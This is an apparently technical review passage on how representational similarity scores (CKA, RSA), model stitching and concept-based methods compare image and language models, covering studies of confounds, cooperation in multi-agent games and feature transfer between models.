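A third experiment replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. The researchers added a small white patch to each photograph the monkeys had seen, again choosing positions to match the distances in the recordings. A network that relied only on the patch matched the monkeys as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. The monkeys had seen the photographs without patches, so their inputs differed slightly from those of the network that relied on the patch.

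The last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues tested whether networks could match brain recordings without pixels arranged to fit those recordings. Image collections usually have a hierarchy of categories, and several properties can follow it at once. Animals, for example, tend to resemble one another more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture. The experiment used the 92 images on which Kriegeskorte and colleagues had compared humans with monkeys. Without consulting the brain data, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand according to the hierarchy alone, with those for animate things close together and those for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting networks still matched human recordings as well as a normally trained network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Any property that follows the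 hierarchy could therefore produce a high score.

These results weaken a conclusion that was common in the 2010s. In 2015 Kriegeskorte wrote that networks for object recognition learn internal representations "highly similar" to those in the inferior temporal cortex of humans and other primates. Dujmović and colleagues show that a network with a one-pixel strategy can get the same score, so the score alone can't establish that networks and brains recognise objects in the same way. They do not show that his claim is false, or that a confound produced any published score. Such a confound would be hard to find because natural photographs vary in so many ways.

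One reply is that the geometry is the representation. According to holism, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. Two systems with the same distances between their representations then represent the world alike by definition, so the pixel network represents the classes as the ordinary network does. On the externalist view, a representation's meaning depends on its relation to things in the world, so the two networks represent different things. Holism is coherent, but it makes the score much less useful for explaining behaviour, because a pixel detector and a shape detector fail on different inputs, and a holist who calls them alike still has to find out which kind a given network is. Dujmović and colleagues add that even a holist should worry about the modulation effect, because the same two systems have similar geometries on one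 set of inputs and dissimilar ones on another.

### Low scores between models that compute the same function

The inference from a low score to different behaviour fails too, and a short calculation shows why. Take a layer in which each unit sets negative values to zero. Multiply the weights and the constant that feed one unit by 10, and divide the weights that lead out of it by 10. The unit's activation is now ten times larger on every input, but its effect on the next layer is the same as before. The network's output is therefore the same for every possible input. If the layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, the CKA between the old representation and the new one is

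(99 + 100) / (√100 × √(99 + 100²)) ≈ 0.20

A score of 0.20 would normally suggest two quite different layers.

Usama and Chang cite two earlier results of this kind. Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that CKA is sensitive to changes in a representation that don't change the network's function. Braun, Grant and Saxe proved in 2025 that representational and functional similarity can be entirely unrelated in deep linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by one matrix after another. The next matrix can undo any invertible transformation G of a hidden representation, so the output stays the same. This also holds for a rotation, but G can stretch or shrink the distances between the inputs' representations in almost any way.

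CCA gives the same score whatever G is, so it avoids this failure, but this also makes it treat faint directions like strong ones. For CKA and RSA, how much the problem matters depends on which of the equivalent networks training produces. If training always led to about the same G, the other solutions would matter only in theory. To see how much G varies in practice, we need to look at trained networks.

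### How far the score depends on the comparison inputs

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation as they get better at their tasks, whatever their training data or objective. Ciernik and colleagues asked whether this convergence might be partly an artefact of the data sets researchers commonly use.

They computed linear CKA between every pair of 64 image models on each of 23 data sets, which included everyday objects, flowers, aircraft and medical scans. This gave 2,016 scores per data set. They then correlated the scores from every two data sets to see whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one were also relatively similar on the other. The mean correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so scores on one data set account for about 57% of the variance in scores on another. The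 ranking of model pairs therefore carries over reasonably well, but the scores themselves often do not. Scores varied most between data sets for pairs with middling mean scores, and less for pairs with very high or very low ones.

Similarity scores from some data sets, particularly the aircraft photographs and two sets of medical images, agreed with those from hardly any of the others. Training objective affected the consistency of the scores more than the models' architecture or size did. Scores were most consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent between models trained on labelled images and models trained on images and captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on particular categories produces features that suit those categories and generalise poorly to images without them.

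They also tested whether similar models perform similarly, by comparing each pair's CKA with the difference between the two models' accuracies. On datasets limited to a single domain, such as flowers, the relationship was strong. More similar pairs had smaller accuracy gaps, and no pair of accurate models had dissimilar representations. On ImageNet-1k, a large dataset covering a thousand classes, the relationship was weak, and many pairs of highly accurate models had low CKA. On specialised data such as medical scans, the correlation was consistently low.

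This is probably because, as Ciernik and colleagues propose, varied photographs offer several ways to reach the right answer. A model can recognise a boat from its hull or from the water around it. There are fewer ways to tell two closely related flowers apart, so models that succeed end up with similar representations. If this is right, we can infer little about two models' relative accuracy from a low similarity score on a varied data set. Even on single domains, the strong relationship is only between similarity and the accuracy gap, and two equally accurate models can make entirely different mistakes.

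The Platonic hypothesis is poorly supported as a claim about all inputs. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that whether it holds depends on the data set.

### Language models answering the same questions

Usama and Chang examined this question in language models in May 2026. Their main analysis covers 14 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations to complete). They sorted the problems by how many of the models answered correctly, and averaged CKA over all 91 pairs of models.

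The models' representations were more similar on problems that few of them solved than on problems that most of them solved. Mean CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same when the researchers added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and it was larger in four models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. If models converged by learning to represent the world correctly, one would expect similarity to be highest on the problems that most of them solve.

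Usama and Chang also divided the problems separately for each pair of models, according to the answers the two gave.

| Answers given by the two models | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |
| Both correct | 0.897 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |

In these results, the representations were more alike on problems where the models disagreed, so CKA fails the most direct test here of whether it tracks agreement. Some of the differences between rows may arise because ordinary CKA tends to rise as the number of inputs falls, and the number of problems in each row differs from pair to pair. This can't explain much of the gap between hard and easy problems, because those two groups are of similar size.

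The gap in CKA between hard and easy problems varies by type of problem. It was 0.110 in science and 0.084 on misconceptions, but only 0.007 on everyday situations. In mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. These four gaps average about 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all the problems together, so part of the overall gap may reflect a different mix of benchmarks among the hard and easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because few methods give the right answer, which forces successful models to compute in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say that it needs independent testing.

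They also compared untrained models with random weights, which had a mean CKA of 0.864 with one another, while the trained models had 0.612. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared architecture. A researcher who finds a CKA of 0.8 between two trained models needs to know what two untrained ones would score before concluding that the trained models learned anything in common.

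The score also depended heavily on the layer. The researchers split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Mean CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models read problems similarly but produce answers differently. That is plausible, but they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

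High similarity might still matter if the shared information determined the answers. To test this, Usama and Chang trained a linear classifier to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions it relied on changed 5.5% of answers on the 224 easier problems. The models seem to share some information about correctness but hardly use it to answer. However, the classifier was so weak that its directions may have missed most of the relevant information.

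### Language models playing games together

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable result. The researchers paired 23 language models in every combination, including each model with itself, giving 276 pairs. They measured CKA on texts unrelated to the games the models played, and averaged it over every combination of a layer in one model with a layer in the other. A model can therefore score below 1 with itself, because its early layers differ from its late ones.

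Four of the games reward cooperation. In the first, a model gives a one-word hint and its partner guesses the secret word. In the second, each player starts with $100 and decides how much to pay into a common pot, which grows by 30% and is then split equally. A player gets back only 65 cents of each dollar they pay in, so paying nothing is the selfish choice, but both players gain if both contribute. In the third, each player demands part of a dollar, and neither gets anything if their demands total more than a dollar. In the fourth, each player tries to name a number close to two-thirds of the average of their choices.

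Some models do better than others with any partner, so a plain correlation between CKA and results would be misleading. Potter and colleagues fitted

Yᵢⱼ = α + β·CKAᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where Yᵢⱼ is the outcome when model i plays model j, the terms uᵢ and vⱼ absorb each model's general tendencies, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining error. The coefficient β then measures whether more similar pairs do better than their members' general tendencies would predict.

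Pairs of models with more similar internal representations did better in all four games. With CKA measured on Wikipedia text, going from a score of 0 to a score of 1 corresponded to 88% more correct guesses, 35% more money in the common-pot game and 30% more in the divided-dollar game. The number-guessing score rose by only 4.5%, probably because that game has a single best strategy, which is for both players always to choose zero. The real pairs did not cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and over the range observed, correct guesses rose by 66%. Three other sets of comparison texts, on mathematics and truthfulness, gave similar results.

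Four creative tasks showed the opposite trend. Two models pooled their ideas for a story, a biography, a haiku or the benefits of a holiday, and then each wrote its own version. The more similar the two models were, the fewer distinct versions they produced, with no consistent change in quality.

Potter and colleagues tested whether CKA predicts success because similar models make similar choices, which helps in these games. When they added the difference between the two players' choices to the regression, CKA still predicted success in the common-pot and divided-dollar games, but not in the number-guessing game. CKA also remained a predictor after they controlled for whether the models were identical, belonged to the same family, used the same tokenizer or differed in size. In that analysis it had the largest coefficient of the five predictors, but cooperation differed by only 0.06 standard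 deviations between the least and the most similar pairs.

So a similarity score can carry information about behaviour, but here it predicts how well two models do together rather than whether they behave alike. Two equally greedy players of the divided-dollar game behave identically and both earn nothing. The study is also correlational, and the researchers could not measure how much the models' training data overlapped. That overlap might explain both the similarity and the cooperation. The association was strongest for the earliest third of the layers. Potter and colleagues take this as a hint that similar models share a basic understanding of words, but CKA can't show what they share.

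This result is compatible with Usama and Chang's. Potter and colleagues compared different pairs of models on the same texts, while Usama and Chang compared different sets of problems, averaging over the same pairs. More similar pairs could cooperate better even if every pair were most similar on the problems that both models fail.

### Where similarity scores work well

When a behaviour consists of judging similarity, the distances between a model's representations of the inputs are directly relevant. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used 1.46 million human judgements of which image in a set of three was the odd one out. For each network, they found the two images with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's choice. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time, and no method could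 exceed about 67% because people disagree among themselves.

Accuracy on ImageNet was almost uncorrelated with how often a network agreed with people (r = 0.099). For example, two networks with the same design but different training objectives classified 77.9% and 77.6% of ImageNet images correctly, but agreed with people on 52.8% and 45.8% of the sets.

Even here, the raw distances can mislead. AlexNet, an early image network, agreed with people 50.5% of the time, while CLIP ViT-L/14, a much more accurate model trained on images and captions, agreed 46.7% of the time. Muttenthaler and colleagues then used some of the human choices to learn a linear transformation for each network, and tested it on held-out images. AlexNet rose to 53.8% and CLIP to 60.6%, reversing the order. CLIP's activations contained more of what people care about, but the raw distances gave it too little weight. Agreement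 also varied by concept, which a single average score hides. Networks did well on food and animals and badly on sports-related and royal objects.

Scores are also well suited to questions about training and layers, which involve describing a broad pattern across many models. For example, Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA can match corresponding layers, and image models have been found to resemble each other more by training objective than by architecture. The choice of measure may not matter much for such questions. Ciernik and colleagues found that linear CKA, RSA and a version of CKA that emphasises small distances gave highly correlated average scores across model pairs.

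The choice of distance measure matters more when a researcher wants to explain particular responses. Dujmović and colleagues cite Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who compared many distance measures on brain data and found that none was best across studies. They also cite Ramírez, who found that angular and Euclidean distances reveal different aspects of the same recordings.

RSA can test competing explanations when they are stated explicitly. A researcher who suspects that a system responds to brightness can make one table of how much the inputs differ in brightness and another of how much they differ in shape, then see which better matches the differences between the system's representations. The statistical methods from neuroscience account for uncertainty from sampling the inputs, but they can't distinguish the two explanations if brightness and shape always vary together.

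To do that, the researcher has to choose inputs that distinguish between the explanations. Dujmović and colleagues recommend controlled experiments and Golan and colleagues' method of "controversial stimuli", which are inputs on which the models make conflicting predictions. For the pixel networks, a suitable input would be a photograph of a cat with the pixel in the position for "ship". The ordinary network should answer "cat" and the pixel network should answer "ship", however similar their scores were on the original images.

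## Can one model use another model's representation?

Model stitching tests whether the later layers of one model can use another model's representation, which a similarity score does not measure. A researcher feeds activations from the early layers of one model, the sender, through a small trained connecting layer into the later layers of another model, the receiver. If the combined model does the receiver's task about as well as the original receiver did, the receiver's later layers can use the sender's representation.

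*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method with hybrid image networks called "Franken-CNNs". The receiver was AlexNet, which misclassified 43% of ImageNet photographs. The senders were similar networks trained on ImageNet, on photographs of places, or on both. Replacing only AlexNet's first layer with a sender's left the error at 43% for all three senders. Replacing the first five layers raised it to 50% for the sender trained on ImageNet, 52% for the one trained on both and 65% for the one trained on places. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first layers compute generic properties of images and later layers are more specific to the task. Without a connecting layer, the error exceeded 99%, as expected if the units of separately trained networks do not line up.

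### How the test works

Let A≤ₗ(x) be the sender's activations at layer *l* on input x, and let B>ₘ be the receiver's layers after layer *m*. For a task with loss L, such as the share of images misclassified, the stitching penalty is

penalty(A→B) = min L(B>ₘ ∘ s ∘ A≤ₗ) − L(B), over all connecting layers s in a family S

where ∘ means "applied to the output of". The weights of A and B stay fixed, and training adjusts only s. The penalty has the units of the task, so a penalty of 0.03 means three more errors per hundred images. It is harder to say what a fall in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8 means.

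The four photographs show that stitching can fail even when the similarity score is high. Model A separated day from night, model B separated indoors from outdoors, and their CKA was 0.988. Suppose we stitch A into B and allow s to be any linear map plus a constant. B's output should be yes for the two indoor photographs, which A represents at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and no for the two outdoor ones, at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). Each pair lies at opposite corners of a rectangle, so no straight line separates the two pairs, and the stitched model gets at most three of the four photographs right.

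Stitching is also asymmetric. A representation that contains both time and place can replace one that contains only time, but the reverse fails if the later layers use information about place. CKA gives the same number in both directions, so it can't show that one representation contains more than another. Brown and colleagues found such an asymmetry in small language models that differed only in the function applied to each unit (GeLU or SoLU). Stitching a SoLU model into a GeLU model reduced performance more than the reverse. They suggest that the GeLU representations contain more useful information. They also stitched models into themselves, where a perfect connecting layer would copy its input and leave performance unchanged. GeLU models did worse than SoLU models on this test, so part of any drop in performance may come from imperfect training of the connecting layer.

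The family S determines which differences between the representations the connecting layer can correct. If S contains only reorderings of the units, the sender must have the same units as the receiver in some order. A linear map can also correct for rotation and stretching. If S is too flexible, the connecting layer can learn the task itself. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) mainly used a 1×1 convolution for image networks. This layer applies the same linear map at every position in the image, so it can mix the units at one position but can't move information between positions. As a check, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and the penalty was high, particularly at later layers. When they instead retrained all the later layers, the test could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

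### Evidence that trained networks are interchangeable

Bansal and colleagues tested whether good networks learn roughly the same internal representations. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, using several designs, including a vision transformer. Stitching one member of a pair into the other added at most about three percentage points of error at any layer, although CKA varied widely and was sometimes near 0.

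They obtained a similar result on ImageNet for networks trained with labels and networks that learned their features without labels, where the penalty was at most five points. In a smaller version of this comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded three points. Even a network trained only to tell animals from objects had early layers that worked as well as those of a network trained on all ten classes.

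In other experiments, stitching improved the receiving network. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images reduced the error of a network trained on 10,000. Layers from wider networks likewise improved narrower ones, but not the other way round.

Bansal and colleagues explain the disagreement with CKA partly by irrelevant directions. Suppose we append 1,000 units of random noise to a representation of 100 uncorrelated units, all with the same variance. Given many inputs, the CKA between the old and new representations is

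100 / (√100 × √1100) ≈ 0.30

although nothing useful has changed. A connecting layer can give the noise units zero weight, so the stitching penalty stays at zero. The price is that the result depends on the task, because a direction that is irrelevant to classifying animals may be essential for something else.

### Success with the wrong information

Ignoring irrelevant directions is a benefit only if the connecting layer uses the same information as the two models. Early results suggested that it might not. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez et al., 2022) reported that stitching could reach high accuracy even when it connected late layers of one network to much earlier layers of another.

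In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this by controlling which cue each network learned. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits on backgrounds whose colour varied at random, and another to recognise the colour of plain patches with no digits. They then replaced the digit network's early layers with the colour network's and trained the connecting layer on images where each digit always had its own colour, so either cue gave the right answer. The combined network scored 99.9% on these images, compared with 97.8% for the digit network alone.

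To check whether the colour network's early layers still passed on the shape of the digit, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images and stitched colour networks into networks trained on grey digits. Accuracy was 100% at every layer they tested.

They then replaced the sender with noise. For each class they drew a random vector, made many slightly perturbed copies of it, and fed these into a network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest points, 96.6% at the third and 100% after that, compared with 76.1% for the network on real photographs. In another test, they stitched an ImageNet model into a birdsong classifier and trained the connecting layer to sort ten kinds of photograph into the ten birdsong classes. At the last layer, 88.4% of the photographs were sorted correctly, while the classifier's accuracy on birdsong was 78.0%.

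Smith and colleagues attribute these successes to clustering, and simple algebra shows why clustering is enough. Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters with centres c₁ to c₁₀, and the receiver gives the ten desired answers at points t₁ to t₁₀. If the centres are linearly independent, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions almost certainly are, some linear map T satisfies Tcᵢ = tᵢ for every i, wherever the points tᵢ lie. The connecting layer then works as a lookup table from clusters to answers, regardless of what the clusters have in common. A 1×1 convolution is more restricted than T, which may be one reason early layers were harder to stitch. When the researchers spread the noise more widely around its centres, accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts.

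The noise and birdsong experiments depart from the usual procedure because they train the connecting layer on a task that the receiver never learned. The coloured-digit experiment follows the usual procedure, and it is enough to show that a successful stitch doesn't prove that two models use the same information. It also casts doubt on stitching as a measure of a representation's quality. The digit network became more accurate when given the colour network's early layers, but the colour network also became more accurate when given the digit network's early layers, rising from 68.6% to 98.5%. If higher accuracy meant a better representation, each network's representation would be better than the other's. The digit network also improved when stitched into itself, from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the connecting layer was doing more than aligning units.

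### Making the test stricter

One response is to leave out the connecting layer. This is possible when the models are fine-tuned from the same base model, because their units usually still correspond. Brown and colleagues used 100 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary examples. On a harder test set, some used the structure of the sentences while others relied on shared words, a strategy that can't distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

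Brown and colleagues took the ten best and ten worst copies on the harder test and stitched them together using only ordinary examples. Swapping early layers barely reduced accuracy. Once the sender supplied more than about three-quarters of the layers, stitching between the two groups reduced accuracy substantially, while stitching within a group still had almost no effect. Stitching therefore detected and located a difference in strategy that didn't show up in accuracy on ordinary examples. It didn't identify the strategies, which the researchers knew from the harder test set.

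Relative representations can connect separately trained models without a trained layer between them. They describe each input by its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that a decoder that reads these descriptions can work with a new encoder without further training. This removes the lookup table, but two networks that rely on different cues could still produce the same pattern of similarities, as the networks trained on single pixels did under RSA.

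Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reply to Smith and colleagues more directly. They keep the connecting layer but change the images used to train it. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations almost match those for the original. They then train the connecting layer so that the stitched model responds to these synthetic images as the receiver does. If the sender recognises cats by a coloured pixel, the synthetic version of a cat image must contain that pixel but need not show a cat. A receiver that relies on shape will not respond to it as a cat, so the connecting layer has no consistent "cat" response to learn.

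They tested this by stitching four senders into one CIFAR-10 network and measuring how often the result agreed with that network. Under ordinary stitching, even a sender trained on coloured pixels reached high agreement at deep layers, whether they trained the connecting layer on the correct labels, the receiver's outputs or its internal activations. With the synthetic images, the pixel sender's agreement fell to chance. A connecting layer trained on the synthetic images with the correct labels still did about as well as in ordinary stitching, so the images were not simply too garbled to learn from.

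This convincingly answers the cases that Smith and colleagues raised, at least for image classifiers, the only models tested. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of functional similarity to check the method against. Low agreement shows only that the receiver distinguishes images that the sender treats as the same, so researchers still have to work out what the distinction is.

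### Moving features between language models

A connecting layer can also carry individual directions from one model to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* for three pairs of language models, each a smaller and a larger model from the same family. For each pair, they trained one linear map with a constant term from the small model to the large one, and another from the large model to the small one. They trained each map to reproduce the residual stream of the model it mapped to, and an extra loss term pushed the two maps to undo each other.

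The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original performance, which is fair for GPT-2 small into medium but less so for Gemma. The rise in loss from 2.36 to 3.28 means that the stitched model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 40% of the probability that the larger model gave it. No stitched model beat either of its parents, unlike in the image experiments, where better early layers helped. The training objective may partly explain this difference, since these maps were trained to match activations, while the image experiments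 minimised errors on the task.

The maps can transfer a whole sparse autoencoder. Suppose the smaller model's SAE computes z = σ(Wh + b) and rebuilds h as Dz. If P↓ is the matrix of the map from the larger model to the smaller one, and P↑ is the matrix of the map in the other direction, the larger model's version replaces W with WP↓ and D with P↑D. The transferred SAEs rebuilt activations better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, partly because they can detect and write only as many independent directions as the smaller model has. Using them as starting points still reduced the computation needed to train a good SAE on the larger Pythia model by 30% to 50%.

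To find out which features transferred, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic otherwise. They then multiplied each feature's activation by its direct effect on the score of the next token, and correlated this product between the two GPT-2 models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features varied more, with many transferring very well and many others poorly.

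A few features with known functions also kept those functions in the larger model. Two features associated with the model's uncertainty about the next token kept their characteristic geometry. Another feature reduced the activity of an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) in the smaller model. In the larger model, it reduced the activity of one head but increased that of another.

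A concept can transfer poorly even if the larger model has it, although some researchers use a map's failures to score how exclusive a feature is to one model. The map may fit rare concepts badly because its training rewards accuracy on common text. Consistent with this, steering vectors that made one Gemma model respond in another language worked well in the other model for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common languages.

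### Present, but unnamed and perhaps unused

If a steering vector for French from one model also makes a second model write French, that is better evidence about a concept than a low stitching penalty, because the researcher chose the concept beforehand and checked its effect on the output. An ordinary stitch moves the whole representation at once, so it shows that the information needed for the task was there, but not which concept supplied it.

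It also can't show that the sender used that information. Suppose model A again has the faint third unit from the CCA example, which separates indoors from outdoors at ±0.01, and A's later layers don't use it. A connecting layer can multiply this unit by 100 and pass it to model B, which then answers all four photographs correctly. The penalty falls to zero, but A still answers by the time of day. To find out whether A uses the unit, we would have to hold it at zero in A and check whether any of A's answers change.

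## What does a concept-level explanation say that a score does not?

A similarity score or a stitching penalty can show that two models differ without showing how. A concept-level explanation of a difference in behaviour must name a concept, identify the model that has it and the inputs on which it appears, and include evidence that it affects the output. Anthropic's researchers provided all four when they traced Qwen's refusals about Tiananmen Square to a component labelled "Chinese Communist Party alignment" and ended the refusals by suppressing it.

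The concept's name lets an evaluator predict what the models will do with new inputs, and the list of inputs lets other people check whether the name fits. Evidence that the concept affects the output is the hardest to get by comparing representations, because a model can represent a concept without using it.

### Recovering the concepts in the four photographs

In the four-photograph example, CKA was 0.988 even though model A separated day from night and model B separated indoors from outdoors. If we have only the two tables of squared distances and don't know what the units respond to, we can still subtract one table from the other.

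| Pair | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cat–car | 36 | 40 | −4 |
| Cat–truck | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Dog–car | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Dog–truck | 36 | 40 | −4 |
| Car–truck | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The distinction between animals and vehicles disappears because both models make it. The negative entries are for pairs that A places closer together than B does, which are the cat and the car, both photographed in the daytime, and the dog and the truck, both photographed at night. The positive entries are for pairs that B places closer together, which are the cat and the truck, both indoors, and the dog and the car, both outdoors. RSA starts from the same two tables but loses this pattern when it correlates them.

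*Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) subtracts one model's table of kernel values, such as inner products, from the other's and computes the eigenvectors of the difference. An eigenvector is a pattern over the inputs that is only rescaled when multiplied by the difference table, by a factor called the eigenvalue. For the photographs, the difference in inner products is 2 for cat–car and dog–truck, −2 for cat–truck and dog–car, and 0 everywhere else. With the photographs in the order cat, dog, car, truck, day versus night is the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which has eigenvalue 4 and is stronger in A. Indoors versus outdoors is (1, −1, −1, 1), which has eigenvalue −4 and is stronger in B. Animals versus vehicles, (1, 1, −1, −1), has eigenvalue 0. A later method, *KODA* (2026), searches directly for groups of inputs that are strong in one model and weak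 in the other.

The subtraction groups the photographs but doesn't name the groups. If the cat and the car are also the two brightest pictures, A may be responding to brightness, and these four photographs can't show whether it is. A photograph of a floodlit stadium at night could, because we would expect it in a different position under each of the two names.

Now suppose that both models answer yes whenever their first unit, rather than their second, is positive. Both then answer yes to the cat and the dog and no to the car and the truck, so they agree on every photograph. The activations have not changed, so CKA is still 0.988 and the subtraction still shows that A distinguishes day from night and B distinguishes indoors from outdoors. This difference in concepts no longer produces any difference in behaviour.

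We have to intervene on the second unit to tell the two cases apart. If we reverse its sign in A, all four of A's answers change under the original rule and none change under the new one. Comparing the models' answers would show that the models disagree in one case and agree in the other, but not that the second unit is responsible.

### Splitting a score between concepts

A score can also be broken down into contributions from separate concepts. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, did this for four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. One had learned from labelled images, one from images with captions, and two from images alone. The researchers clustered the activations of each layer and treated every cluster as a concept. Each input *i* then has a membership P(i) between 0 and 1 in a concept of one model, and a membership Q(i)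 in a concept of the other. The distance between the two concepts is the average, over all pairs of inputs, of

| |P(i) − P(j)| − |Q(i) − Q(j)| |

Two concepts are therefore close if they separate the same pairs of inputs. In the photographs, "animal" in A and "animal" in B separate the same pairs, so their distance is 0. "Day" in A and "indoors" in B differ on four of the six pairs, so their distance is 2/3. A table of these distances shows where the models agree and disagree, which a single number does not.

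The clusters can have any shape, so this method doesn't require concepts to be directions in activation space. Vielhaben and colleagues used it to show that models trained with more supervision had less semantic structure in their representations. The clusters show what a model represents, but not which concepts it uses to reach its answers.

### Predicting one model's concepts from the other's activations

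*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) added a test of whether the concepts matter to a model's decisions. Its method, RSVC, compares image classifiers one class at a time.

To compare models A and B on the class "barbell", the researchers first collect the images that each model classifies as barbells. They cut every image into 16 patches, since a patch is more likely than a whole photograph to contain just one concept. They then record A's activations X on the patches and factor them approximately as

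X ≈ UC

Each row of C is a concept vector, and each column of U lists how strongly one concept is present in every patch, with no negative values. This resembles a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, but with only ten concepts per class and no network to compute the strengths. The researchers do the same for B, then recompute both models' concept strengths on the combined set of patches.

The next step is to find out whether B has A's concepts. For each column u of U, the researchers look for a weighted sum of B's units that predicts it. If Y is B's table of activations, they choose the weights w to minimise

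(1/n)‖Yw − u‖² + λ‖w‖₁

where the right-hand term pushes most of the weights to zero. They then correlate the predicted strengths with the actual ones on images that they did not use to fit the weights. A correlation near 1 means that B's activations contain the concept. A correlation near 0 means that no such weighted sum of B's units recovers it. As a baseline, the researchers also predict A's concepts from A's own activations, because even this prediction is imperfect.

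Matching concepts extracted from both models would be simpler, but the extraction can create differences of its own. It might put a dog's ears and snout into one concept for A and into two for B, even though both models represent both parts. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that direct matching usually gave lower similarities than prediction from the activations.

They tested RSVC on two networks they had trained to differ. In one network's training photographs, they put a pink square on 70% of the images of the common eider, a sea duck, so the square was a useful clue to the species. In the other's, they put the square on half of the images of every species, so it was useless as a clue. The first network developed a concept that was strongest on patches containing the square. The second network's activations did not predict this concept (the correlation was about 0), but they predicted two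 other eider concepts well, the bird's black and white pattern and the water behind it.

RSVC therefore isolated the one difference that the researchers had planted. RSA missed a similar shortcut in Dujmović and colleagues' single-pixel networks, but that team had chosen the pixel positions to produce a high RSA score, whereas the pink squares were in random positions.

### Testing whether a missing concept matters

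A concept that B lacks may be irrelevant to A's decisions. In the replacement test, the researchers replace one column of U with B's prediction of it, rebuild A's activations from the altered table, and pass them to the part of A that chooses the class. If A's answers change, A was relying on information that no weighted sum of B's units could supply. To allow for errors in the regression, the researchers compare this result with the result of inserting the column predicted from A's own activations.

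The test separates the two cases in the photograph example. B's two units together distinguish day from night, since the daytime pictures show the animal indoors and the vehicle outdoors. But no weighted sum of the units tracks this distinction, so RSVC's best prediction of A's second unit is its mean, which is 0. When this value replaces the second unit on every photograph, A's original rule answers no to everything, which changes its answers for the cat and the car. If A answers by its first unit instead, none of its answers change. The prediction is equally poor in both cases, so only the replacement shows whether A's answers depend on the poorly predicted concept.

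Kondapaneni and colleagues applied RSVC to four pairs of image models. One pair combined ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a small vision transformer, and another combined DINO with MAE, two transformers trained on unlabelled images and then fine-tuned on birds. In most cases, one model's activations predicted the other's concepts with a correlation above 0.6. Replacing an important concept with its prediction changed the model's output more when the prediction was worse, while replacing an unimportant one had no effect even when the prediction was bad.

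In every pair except DINO and MAE, some concepts were important to one model but poorly predicted by the other, which means RSVC largely failed to find them there. But the researchers attribute most of the difference between models to moderately important concepts that the other model predicts moderately well. If they are right, a difference in behaviour will often come from many partial differences, and a short list of missing concepts will leave out much of the explanation.

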